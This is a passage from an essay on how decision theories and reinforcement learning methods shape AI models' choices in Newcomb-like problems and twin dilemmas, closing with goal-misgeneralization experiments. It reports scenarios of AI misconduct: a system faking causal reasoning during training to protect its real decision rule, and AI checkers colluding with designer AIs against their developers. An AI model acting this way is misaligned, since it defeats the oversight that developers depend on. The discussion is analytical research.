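Self-knowledge can also make a CDT agent act like an evidential one. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends CDT and argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. The participant then can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Suppose it thinks the odds are even and cares about how much the real participant wins. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if the participant is the simulation, and forgoes $1,000 if it is real. The expected gain is $500,000 and the expected loss is $500, so CDT recommends taking one box.

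Neal thinks that predictors who only exploit statistical patterns could exist today, and that CDT rightly recommends taking both boxes against them. For the theories to disagree, Neal has to stipulate that nothing participants know about themselves, including how their deliberation is going, changes how accurate they expect the predictor to be. Someone testing a real model can't assume that this condition holds, as they could in a thought experiment.

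Lewis points out at the end of his paper that self-knowledge has a limit. If an agent were certain it would take both boxes, it would no longer be deliberating, and the probability of getting a million given that it takes one box would be undefined. So any agent still deliberating must be unsure about its beliefs, its desires, or the standard it will follow.

### What Yudkowsky's list includes

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that "reality hits back" at false beliefs. He lists questions that have something like a single answer, including which of a system's possible actions would affect the world "in a way that causes reality to have certain properties." He treats the choice of a utility function differently, and does not say whether a decision rule belongs with those questions or with utility functions.

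If "causes" is taken literally, this is the question a CDT agent asks. Such an agent considers what an act would bring about and ignores what the act would be evidence for. But Yudkowsky rejects CDT, so he is very unlikely to have meant that reality pushes every capable system toward it. He may have been using "causes" loosely, so that an agent's output in Newcomb's problem could count as causing the box to be full.

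On the literal reading, the claim is true but doesn't settle much. Experiments can show what an act would cause, and an evidential agent building a bridge needs to know this as much as a causal agent does. The two agents can agree that taking one box has no effect on the contents and still disagree about whether that is a reason to take both. The loose reading would settle the standard, but only by assuming that the kind of dependence FDT uses is the kind that matters. A two-boxer would deny this, and no experiment with boxes would prove them wrong.

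Yudkowsky's general argument still explains why agents of every kind become good at predicting the results of their actions, but it does not show that they will come to weigh those predictions the same way.

### Whether any score is neutral

One-boxers get the million and two-boxers get a thousand, which could count as the world correcting CDT through money rather than prediction errors. Lewis replied that the two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already not there when they chose. He quoted Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded that "irrationality will be richly rewarded" if a good predictor rewards it.

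Lewis tested whether the other side had to accept this moral by imagining a predictor that leaves the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. If either taking one box or taking both were irrational, choosing that option would be strong evidence that the million was there, so EDT would recommend it. If the two options were tied, neither would be irrational, so the predictor would never leave the million. Taking both would then be ahead by $1,000, which would break the tie. Every case leads to a contradiction, so the game is impossible.

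A predictor can therefore arrange for CDT agents to expect to be poorer. It cannot do this to EDT agents, because EDT recommends whichever option they expect to make them richest. Lewis called the result a standoff, because evidentialists can treat expected riches as a mark of rationality and causalists can refuse to, both without contradicting themselves.

A referee would have to decide which agents to compare. Among people who face a full box, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. Among people who face an empty box, two-boxers also get $1,000 more. If the comparison covers everyone who meets the same predictor, one-boxers get $979,000 more on average. It seems fair to give the agents identical circumstances except for their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to, but the theories differ on whether a choice makes a difference to the box.

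XOR blackmail shows that EDT can lose by such a change of comparison as well as gain by it. The figures below use the earlier version, with a 10% chance that the termite rumor is true and a predictor who makes no mistakes:

| Homeowners in the comparison | Average loss of those who pay | Average loss of those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who receive the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| All those who hear the rumor | $100,900 | $100,000 |

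EDT recommends paying, which looks far better among people holding the letter, while FDT recommends refusing, which looks slightly better among everyone who might have received one. The table contains no errors, but it doesn't determine which row to use.

Oesterheld generalizes the point in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, arguing that there is no agreed way to say which theory does better even on a single problem. He suspects that choosing a metric is about as hard as choosing a theory, because plausible metrics and plausible theories match up fairly easily. Tournaments with many problems don't avoid this, because someone has to decide how often each problem comes up. Weatherson (2024) notes in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?* that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other, and he gives a case with several successive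 choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

Philosophers don't always agree on the results of a single case, either. In 2019, Ian Wells published a problem in which followers of EDT supposedly end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities. Arif Ahmed replied in *Equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere* that the example could describe four different decision problems, and that in each of them followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT.

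Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes measuring a theory by how well people would do on average if it were enforced on a whole population, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one he calls personal decision theory, which tells agents to maximize a model of what they themselves would get from each act. His definition makes claims about performance precise enough to check. But someone who thinks rationality is about the best act for one person in one situation need not accept a measure based on the effects of imposing a theory on everyone.

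Developers may not need a neutral score, because they can judge a decision rule by their own aims. A developer who wants copies of an AI to earn a high total in the twin prisoner's dilemma will count defection as a mistake. The same developer may count cooperation as a mistake when one copy is supposed to catch another's sabotage. In both cases the correction comes from what the developer wants, as it does when developers correct an AI's goals.

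### What a causal agent would change about itself

A system usually has a reason to keep its goals, but a CDT agent has a reason to change its decision rule. Suppose it learns in January that a 99% accurate predictor will examine it in March and offer it the two boxes of Newcomb's problem in December. If it makes itself a one-boxer now, the predictor will probably notice and put $1 million in the opaque box. The change would cause its expected payoff to rise from $11,000 to $990,000, so CDT recommends it.

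If the agent first thinks about all this in June, CDT recommends taking both boxes in the game for which the predictor examined it in March, because nothing the agent does in June can affect what the predictor found. Becoming a one-boxer for that game would cost $1,000 and cause no benefit. The agent may still commit itself to taking one box in games where the predictor has yet to examine it.

Decision theorists call the resulting rule son-of-CDT. In a comment on the essay *Can you control the past*, a critic of CDT complains that such an agent still ignores correlations that existed before it changed itself. If the prediction was made before the change, the agent takes both boxes, even if the predictor foresaw the deliberation that led to the change. The critic concludes that "there's no real way for a CDT agent to fix itself."

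So two agents that start with the same rule can end up with different ones. The agent that reflected in January takes one box in December and probably becomes a millionaire, while the one that waited until June takes both and probably gets $1,000. Neither made a mistake by CDT's standards, and neither has a reason to adopt the other's rule, because no later commitment can affect the March prediction.

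Reflection can also change an EDT agent. In XOR blackmail, before any letter arrives, an EDT homeowner expects to be $900 better off if it resolves to refuse than if it resolves to pay, so one that thinks ahead will want to bind itself to refuse. One that first considers the problem after the letter arrives will pay. An FDT agent refuses in either case and has no reason to bind itself.

Reflection therefore puts pressure on decision rules that it doesn't put on goals. Thinking harder makes a CDT agent stop being a plain CDT agent, but it doesn't make a paperclip maximizer want fewer paperclips. The pressure favors rules that work well as policies chosen in advance, but agents don't all end up with the same rule, because what an agent changes depends on the theory it starts with and when it reflects. Son-of-CDT and FDT both seem to be rules an agent would keep, just as many different goals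 are stable under reflection in Yudkowsky's account.

Whether a trained decision rule would survive a jump in capability depends partly on the rule. A model trained to follow plain causal decision theory might abandon it as soon as the model was competent enough to plan its own future behavior, and its developers could predict the direction of the change. A model whose rule already recommends what it would have committed itself to in advance would have much less reason to change.

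### The case for convergence

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best case that competent agents will agree on a rule. They argue that FDT, a single simple rule, earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT in the smoking lesion, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. In that last case, a traveler is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take them to town only if they are going to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once the traveler is in town, the rescue has already happened, so paying neither causes it nor gives new evidence of it. CDT and EDT agents would therefore keep the money, and because the driver can tell, they are left to die. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver rescues them.

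The losses in such cases are large and easy to foresee, and an agent that can foresee them may be able to change. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky argued against the usual reply that the predictor just rewards irrationality. That reply might not satisfy a system that aims to get the million dollars, even if it satisfies philosophers.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky extends the expectation of convergence to AI systems with unrelated goals. He imagines developers using one AI to check the designs of another, without knowing that the checker wants paperclips and the designer wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let its designs through, and a checker able to verify the commitment would have a reason to accept. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to be able to act together as if they were one. If so, the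 ability to make and recognize such commitments would come with intelligence, even among agents whose goals differ.

FDT agents also do badly in some cases. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report on an earlier version of the theory's defense, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone deciding whether to have children, which would make them miserable. Their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they prefer a miserable life to none. So FDT recommends having children, and its followers are miserable, while people who follow CDT in the same position decline and are better off. This comparison covers only people who exist to make the choice. A defender who answers that FDT's followers at least exist is widening it to include people who were never born.

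Agreement on FDT would also leave open how much of the world depends on an agent's algorithm. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers two agents that approximate the theory in slightly different ways, as any real pair would. If each reasons in the style of CDT about what its own algorithm's output would cause, it doesn't count the other's output as depending on its own, and both defect. If each treats its output as evidence about what the similar algorithm will do, both cooperate. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, has written that he knows of no compelling argument for the causal style. FDT was meant to replace both causal and evidential decision theory, but the dispute between them recurs within it.

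I expect copies of a language model to face this problem often, since two instances usually have different prompts and conversation histories.

### The case for a value, and for a mixture

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* takes the opposite view, that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. People can still argue about it, but the argument is more like one over the best programming language than one over the chemical structure of benzene. The strongest support for this view is the lack of a score for comparing decision theories. Two agents can agree on every fact about a predictor, forecast their winnings correctly, and still choose differently, just as two agents with different goals can.

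But the comparison with programming languages supports only a limited conclusion. Programmers working on similar problems often settle on the same few languages because the others slow them down, even though no fact makes one language the best. AI systems under similar pressures could likewise settle on similar decision rules even if none of the rules is true.

On a mixed view, an agent can be unsure of its standard and still act sensibly. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, treats doubt between CDT and EDT as doubt about what one ought to do, and recommends hedging. Suppose an altruistic agent is 90% confident in CDT and is considering a sacrifice that does 1 unit of harm according to CDT but 99 units of good according to EDT, because it is evidence that many similar agents will make the same sacrifice. Weighted by the agent's confidence, the sacrifice is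 worth 0.1 × 99 − 0.9 × 1 = 9 units, so the agent should make it. On this view, an agent's goals affect which theory it acts on, since a selfish agent would care much less about what the others do.

The calculation needs a common scale for the two theories' stakes, and neither theory supplies one, so an agent could refuse to compare the stakes without making an arithmetical mistake. But the proposal shows how knowledge, estimates of correlation and values could all contribute to one decision without the agent settling on a single theory.

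Commercial pressure could produce another kind of mixture. In the comments on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, one commenter expected AI companies to have strong incentives to make copies of their models coordinate, since copies that fight over shared work are bad for business. Another replied that son-of-CDT would satisfy those incentives. Copies that cooperate because of a commitment made before they were copied are as useful to a company as copies that cooperate for evidential reasons. A third commenter doubted that training would produce anything so specific, and thought that training models to cooperate would more likely push them toward EDT or FDT, because those are the main theories in their training text that recommend cooperation.

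The two outcomes would differ when a model's choice correlates with choices that none of its own commitments could have influenced, such as those of similar agents in distant parts of the universe. An evidential agent might make sacrifices because of such a correlation, while a son-of-CDT agent would ignore it. A company's customers wouldn't notice this difference in its products, so the company would have no commercial reason to correct it.

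## What reinforcement learning rewards when choices are predicted or copied

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the reward depends only on the situation and the action the agent takes in it. Predictors and copies break this assumption because what they do depends on how likely the agent was to take the action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a wider class of problems, Newcomblike decision processes, in which the reward and the next situation can also depend on the agent's policy.

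Their motivating example is a self-driving car that has to balance speed against the risk of a crash. Suppose its developers randomly choose whether it drives carefully or aggressively each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is and treat the car the same way, so careful driving will probably come out ahead. Then the company sells thousands of these cars, and all of them drive carefully. People learn that the cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Trips take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment didn't measure this effect of having a reputation for careful driving.

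In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probability *p* of taking only the opaque box and fills that box with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. On average, one-boxing earns 10*p* and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 at every value of *p*. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest for an agent that always takes one box.

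What reinforcement learning rewards depends on what the predictor tracks. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the act itself with some fixed accuracy and can foresee any randomizing by the agent. If the accuracy is 99%, one-boxing earns 9.9 on average and two-boxing earns 5.1, so a learner that only records what each act has earned will learn to take one box. That version is an ordinary Markov decision process. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and a predictor can estimate the program's probabilities by running it many times.

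### Learners that estimate the value of each action

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action leads to and, after each attempt, move that action's estimate partway toward the reward received. These learners mostly take the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explore. An epsilon-greedy learner explores by occasionally picking another action at random. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with more for those it rates higher, and becomes less random as a "temperature" setting falls over time.

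Under their main theorem, any policy a learner settles on must be ratifiable if the learner meets two conditions. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given how the environment responds to that policy. The first condition is that the learner becomes greedy, so that in the long run it almost always takes an action it rates at or near the top. The second is that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Three common methods (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) meet the second condition if the learner stores a separate estimate for each action in each situation, never stops exploring, and uses suitable learning rates. The environment must also respond continuously to the policy, without sudden jumps.

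In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is not ratifiable, because when *p* is 1, one-boxing yields 10 and an exploratory two-boxing yields 15. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because when *p* is 0, two-boxing yields 5 and one-boxing yields nothing. The learner therefore cannot settle on always taking one box, even though that is the best policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent who shares the agent's policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching alone. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to defect.

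Ratifiability resembles CDT because it compares actions while holding the environment's response to the policy fixed. More than one policy can be ratifiable. Suppose an agent and its copy each get 2 points if both choose *a*, 1 point if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* one-third of the time are all ratifiable. A learner that starts out mostly choosing *b* may settle on *b* and earn half of what it could.

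The theorem also depends on exploration. A learner that stops trying both boxes may keep taking one forever because it never learns that taking both would yield 15. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove a weaker result, which requires only that all the actions a policy actually takes be equally good, so any policy that always takes the same action meets the requirement.

Even with exploration, the theorem does not imply that a learner will settle on one action. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner has a long history of one-boxing, with an average reward close to 10. It explores two-boxing and gets 15, which raises its average for two-boxing above 10, so it switches. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty, and two-boxing yields 5. After a play or two, the two-boxing average drops below 10 and the learner returns to one-boxing until it explores again. It never settles, but it takes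 one box nearly all the time. A learner that started out two-boxing would keep doing so, since an exploratory one-boxing would yield nothing. The conditions that Bell and colleagues derive for long-run frequencies allow both outcomes.

In other problems, failing to settle on a policy lowers the agent's reward. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. Survival is worth 10, so an agent that chooses at random earns 5 on average and an agent with a fixed choice earns nothing. Choosing at random is also the only ratifiable policy, but an epsilon-greedy learner can't settle on random choice because it always favors one city.

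Softmax learners can mix evenly, but they don't always learn to. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, in which an even mixture is the only ratifiable policy and a softmax learner near it tends to move away. They proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. They also ran simulations:

- In an uneven version of Death in Damascus, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Softmax learners found it reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues ran at least 20,000 trials at each cooling speed.
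- In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss costs 10 and a win pays 1, against an opponent with the learner's own probabilities, neither kind of learner seemed to settle. The epsilon-greedy learners kept switching their favorite action, at longer and longer intervals.

Convergence was slow even on these small problems. Bell and colleagues also left policy-gradient methods, which developers usually use on language models, to future work.

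### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* gave a simple case. Let *p* again be the probability of one-boxing, let *x* be 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 if it takes both, and let the reward be 10*p* − *x*. The agent gains from being likely to one-box but loses 1 whenever it does. Since it one-boxes with probability *p*, its average reward is 10*p* − *p* = 9*p*, which increases with *p*.

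REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods, has the opposite effect. It multiplies each reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with *p*. That rate is 1/*p* for one-boxing and −1/(1 − *p*) for two-boxing. Weighting each term by how often the action occurs gives the expected push on *p*:

*p* × (10*p* − 1) × 1/*p* − (1 − *p*) × 10*p* × 1/(1 − *p*) = (10*p* − 1) − 10*p* = −1

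REINFORCE pushes *p* down at every value, although the average reward rises at a rate of 9 as *p* increases. The update omits a term of 10, the effect of *p* on the reward itself, because REINFORCE is based on the assumption that an action's reward doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to take it.

Suppose *p* starts at 0.8. One-boxing pays 7 and two-boxing pays 8, so training makes two-boxing more likely. When *p* reaches 0.5, the payoffs are 4 and 5, and two-boxing is still ahead by 1. The agent starts with an average payoff of 7.2 and ends up almost always two-boxing and earning almost nothing.

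The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way. If the shared policy cooperates 90% of the time, then:

- cooperating earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
- defecting earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

The average over all attempts is 0.9, so subtracting the group's average gives cooperation a score of −0.1 and defection a score of +0.9. Defection becomes more likely, and the copies earn less on average as they cooperate less. Defection would also win on the raw scores, so the cause isn't the subtraction, which reduces random noise in the updates.

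Average reward fell when researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on such games. One commenter thought that any algorithm that lowers its own score is "catastrophically screwed up". Another replied that the theory predicts this result, because the method improves the policy against copies held fixed. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, the final policy of always defecting earns 1.8, while the original policy earns 0.9. Both commenters have a point, since the method does improve reward against fixed copies, but a developer who wants a high total reward wouldn't ask for that. The developer might not notice the decline in cooperation if the copies are also learning a main task, because progress on that task could raise the total.

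The commenters also disagreed about PPO, another widely used policy-gradient method. One argued that PPO produces EDT agents, which two-box because of the tickle defense, since the training process already has access to *p*. Another thought this explanation was unnecessary because PPO differs from REINFORCE mainly in how it reweights and limits its updates. They eventually agreed that PPO trains the choices CDT recommends when the reward comes directly from the game's payoffs, but they still disagreed about which theory describes those choices, and the payoffs alone aren't enough to determine that.

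### Stable and optimal policies

Researchers have since studied the same difficulty under the name performative reinforcement learning, usually without mentioning decision theory. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) give the example of a bank whose lending policy gradually changes the credit scores of the population it lends to. They credit Bell and colleagues with first proposing this kind of setting.

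Researchers in this field distinguish two goals for training. A performatively stable policy earns the most when the environment it produces is held fixed, while a performatively optimal policy earns the most after the environment has reacted to it. When the reward is 10*p* − *x*, the stable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 0, and the optimal policy is to always take one, which earns 9.

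Most work in the field has aimed at stability. The usual method is to deploy a policy, treat the resulting environment as fixed, find the best policy for it, and repeat. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this method can leave a permanent gap between the policy it produces and the optimal one.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes an algorithm that repeatedly shifts probability toward actions that did well in the environment the current policy produced. Mandal measures one kind of stability by how much some other policy would have gained in those same environments, ignoring the effect that policy would have had on them. For one-step problems, Mandal proves that this potential gain shrinks toward zero however abruptly the environment reacts. When the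 reward is 10*p* − *x*, the potential gain equals the average value of *p* during training, because two-boxing would have earned 1 more each time the agent took one box. So unlike the epsilon-greedy learner, an agent trained with this algorithm can't keep one-boxing most of the time.

In problems with many steps, the result covers only small changes to the policy. In these problems, an agent's policy can affect both which situations it reaches and what it earns in them. Mandal gives an example in which no small change would help, but some larger change always would, even if the agent picks a policy at random for each episode.

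Basu and colleagues aim for an optimal policy. Their method adds the terms that the ordinary update leaves out, which account for the policy's effects on the rewards and on what happens next. When the reward is 10*p* − *x*, this would restore the missing 10 and change the push from −1 to 9. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method gets within some margin of an optimal policy, but if rewards are at most 1 per step, that margin is about as large as the highest total the agent could earn. Their experiments are better evidence, since the method earned much more on average than two algorithms that aim for stability. The method needs an estimate of how the environment responds to the policy. An agent trained this way on Newcomb's problem would have to represent that its probability of one-boxing affects what is in the box.

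Chen and Huang do without such a model by changing the policy slightly in different directions and comparing the total rewards. For example, an agent could try *p* = 0.52 and *p* = 0.48 and earn 4.68 and 4.32. The difference of 0.36, divided by the change of 0.04, gives the correct slope of 9. Their proof that this method reaches the optimum requires the environment to respond smoothly and a bonus for random behavior that is large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. A predictor that tracks the policy very closely might violate the second condition.

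### Perturbed weights and pooled rewards

Evolution strategies apply the same idea to a whole neural network. The training program adds random noise to the network's internal numbers, or weights, to make many slightly different versions. It then moves the original weights toward the versions that scored well. A version with *p* = 0.6 scores 5.4 on average in the 10*p* − *x* game, and one with *p* = 0.4 scores 3.6, so training favors one-boxing.

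In the twin prisoner's dilemma, whether training favors cooperation depends on which opponent each version of the network plays. An agent that cooperates with probability *q* against an opponent that cooperates with probability *r* earns 2*r* − *q* on average. If both players get the same noise, *r* equals *q* and the agent earns *q*. A version that cooperates 60% of the time then earns more than one that cooperates 40% of the time, so training favors cooperation. If each version instead plays against the original network, which cooperates 50% of the time, the more cooperative version earns 0.4 and the less cooperative one earns 0.6, so training favors defection.

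Noise can also reverse the result of a policy-gradient update. Suppose half the copies in a group have *p* = 0.7 and half have *p* = 0.3. An attempt that one-boxes probably came from a copy that was likely to one-box, so it had a better chance of finding the box full. One-boxers earn 4.8 on average and two-boxers earn 4.2. If the program then adjusts the original weights toward the more successful action, *p* rises. If the copies instead have *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.4, one-boxers average 4.2 and two-boxers 4.8, so *p* falls. One-boxers earn more on average when the variance of *p* among the copies is more than a tenth of *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the mean of *p*. An EDT agent equally uncertain about its own *p* would one-box in the same cases.

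One commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* expected evolution strategies to yield only EDT. Another disagreed, pointing to Parfit's hitchhiker, where an EDT agent keeps its money once it has reached town. Versions of a network that are likely to pay would be rescued more often and score higher, so evolution strategies should train the agent to pay, as FDT recommends.

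Something similar might happen without evolution strategies. Another commenter compared different companies' models to separate animal populations. Defectors may take over within each population, but a population of cooperators does better as a whole and could spread. A developer who does several training runs and keeps the model with the highest average score would add a little of this selection between groups. Nobody in the discussion could say whether selection within groups or between them would be stronger.

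A simpler way to train cooperation is to pool the reward, so that each copy's score is the total for both. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2, one defection is worth 1, and mutual defection is worth 0. If the policy cooperates 90% of the time:

- cooperating earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9
- defecting earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

When the agents' rewards are pooled, cooperating is one point better than defecting at every rate of cooperation, so an ordinary policy gradient increases cooperation. AI companies probably pool rewards in a similar way when they train a group of agents to work on one task. But pooling doesn't change what is rewarded in Newcomb's problem, because the agent has no teammate to share rewards with.

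An agent can also avoid the difficulty by calculating the value of whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box always holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 only if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent maximizes its average reward by taking one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both boxes when the accuracy is lower.

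This result is about planning, since the agent starts out knowing all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and has nothing to learn. Comparing the average rewards of the two policies also gives the threshold of 0.55, so the worst-case reasoning isn't needed. Aryal and colleagues show that an agent that evaluates policies instead of acts can take one box without treating its act as evidence. How a language model would come to do this through training is a separate question.

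### Rewards from an evaluator

So far the reward has come from the game's payoffs, but it often comes from an evaluator who judges the agent's choice. Oesterheld analyzed this case in the paper on approval-directed agency. An approval-directed agent tries to maximize its score from an overseer, who scores the choice by estimating how much good it did. There are therefore two decision rules, the one the agent uses to pick the act that will score best and the one the overseer uses to estimate the act's value.

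Suppose the predictor in the standard Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time and the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with. The agent's score then depends only on that money. A CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one, whatever decision theory the overseer prefers.

If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the overseer's decision rule determines what the agent learns to do. An overseer who follows EDT scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. Even a CDT agent will then take one box, because its choice causes its score. An overseer who follows CDT scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing, so even an EDT agent will take both boxes.

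Once the agent has taken one box, it has probably won a million according to both CDT and EDT, so an overseer who believes in CDT has to give one-boxing a high score to be accurate. But accurate scores train the agent to take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. The overseer must either give scores that misstate what the agent probably won or accept an agent that chooses in line with EDT.

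Oesterheld suggests that developers who want an agent to follow the overseer's decision rule should have the overseer assign scores before seeing any results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. The analysis assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and it covers single decisions by agents that have already finished learning about the world. Within those limits, it is relevant to language models because graders often score an answer without seeing its consequences. If the grader scores one-boxing higher, a policy-gradient method can train a model to one-box, even though the same method would train it to two-box on the game's own payoffs.

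### Whether the rule carries over

A model that makes the choices CDT recommends during training may not follow CDT elsewhere. In 2026 the researcher Alex Mallen argued that a reward-seeker, a model that aims to score well on the task it is being graded on, probably would. If a reward-seeker followed EDT, it might sometimes give up reward in its current task because doing so was evidence that its copies would do the same in theirs. Training would penalize this sacrifice, because only the reward in the current task affects how training changes the model's behavior there.

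A clever system could act on CDT during training to protect its real decision rule, just as it could pretend to share its developers' values. Mallen argues that a reward-seeker has no reason to do this, because it cares only about its score on the current task and not about which rule it will follow afterward.

Mallen acknowledges several limits to the argument. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers, and a system with other aims might fake CDT or pick up an unrelated habit that happened to score well. The argument also applies less clearly to systems that seek influence over their own future behavior. A reward-seeker might change its decision rule after a lot of reflection, or praise EDT in a philosophy discussion because it expects a good score for doing so. Released models have tended to express less sympathy for CDT as they have become more capable, so what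 models say may differ from what this kind of training rewards.

The argument also doesn't rule out a reward-seeker that follows EDT throughout training without faking anything. Training penalizes sacrifices, but an EDT agent that knows its own probability of cooperating defects against its copies anyway, so it gets the same rewards as a CDT agent. It might start to cooperate in an unfamiliar situation where it no longer knew how its copies were likely to act. Whether a reward-seeker is likely to follow EDT in this way depends on how well models know their own tendencies.

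One reply to Mallen was that developers partly determine the decision theory by how they allocate rewards. Rewarding each copy for its own success produces an uncooperative, CDT-like policy, while rewarding it when other copies do well produces a cooperative, EDT-like one. The response was that pooling the copies' rewards changes only the reward, not the decision theory. A CDT agent that receives the team's total has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, since doing so adds a point to the total whatever its copy does.

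The response seems right for reward-seekers. A CDT agent with pooled reward and an EDT agent that expects its copy to match its choice both cooperate in training. If someone later scored each copy separately, the CDT agent would defect and the EDT agent would keep cooperating. But some models may learn something other than seeking reward, such as a habit of treating copies as partners. Pooling reward in training might change how these models choose even when reward isn't pooled, and we would need an experiment to find out.

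Rewards can therefore correct a decision rule in a way that prediction errors can't. But when a model's choices are copied or predicted, switching between policy gradients, evolution strategies and pooled scoring can reverse which choice training favors. By contrast, a model that adds numbers wrongly will lose reward under all three methods. Developers may pick a method because it is efficient or stable, without considering its effect on the model's decision rule.

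## Experiments on how far trained values carry

Researchers can use reinforcement learning theory to predict which choices a training method will favor, but they need experiments to find out how far those choices will carry into situations unlike the training. They have run such experiments on values for longer than on decision rules, first in video games and more recently in language models.

### The coin at the end of the level

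In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still navigated skillfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

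Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, and Alice's assistant was a hypothetical case of it. The agent earns little reward in a new environment because it capably pursues something else. To distinguish this from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent had no goal, only fixed reactions. If reward is low and the path is more probable with a goal, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

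The number of coins collected can be misleading, because an agent that isn't pursuing the coin will often run into it anyway. In a follow-up study named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Once researchers knew what to vary in training, they could easily fix the failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, it learned to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. An agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

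The experiment also bears on Beren Millidge's argument that judging outcomes generalizes better than bringing them about. The agents had one component that chose actions and another, the critic, that predicted future reward. The critic predicted high reward near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, so it had not learned to value the coin either. It gave its highest ratings to positions just before the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Judgment and action both failed, in different ways. However, the critic was trained only on a video game, so it had much less information about what its developers wanted than a language model does.

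CoinRun comes close to testing skills and goals under the same change in environment, since an agent counts as misgeneralizing only if it misses the coin and still reaches the end of an altered level. But moving the coin changed only the correct target and left the jumps and enemies as they were. With new kinds of enemies and the coin in its usual place, an agent might have headed for the correct target and died on the way. The experiment shows that training can produce competence without the intended goal, but not that goals carry over to fewer environments than skills, because the goal the agents did learn, moving right, carried over very well.

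### Stories about well-behaved AI

Pretraining data includes many stories about AI systems that turn on people, and some researchers worry that language models learn to behave the same way. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether better stories improve models' behavior.

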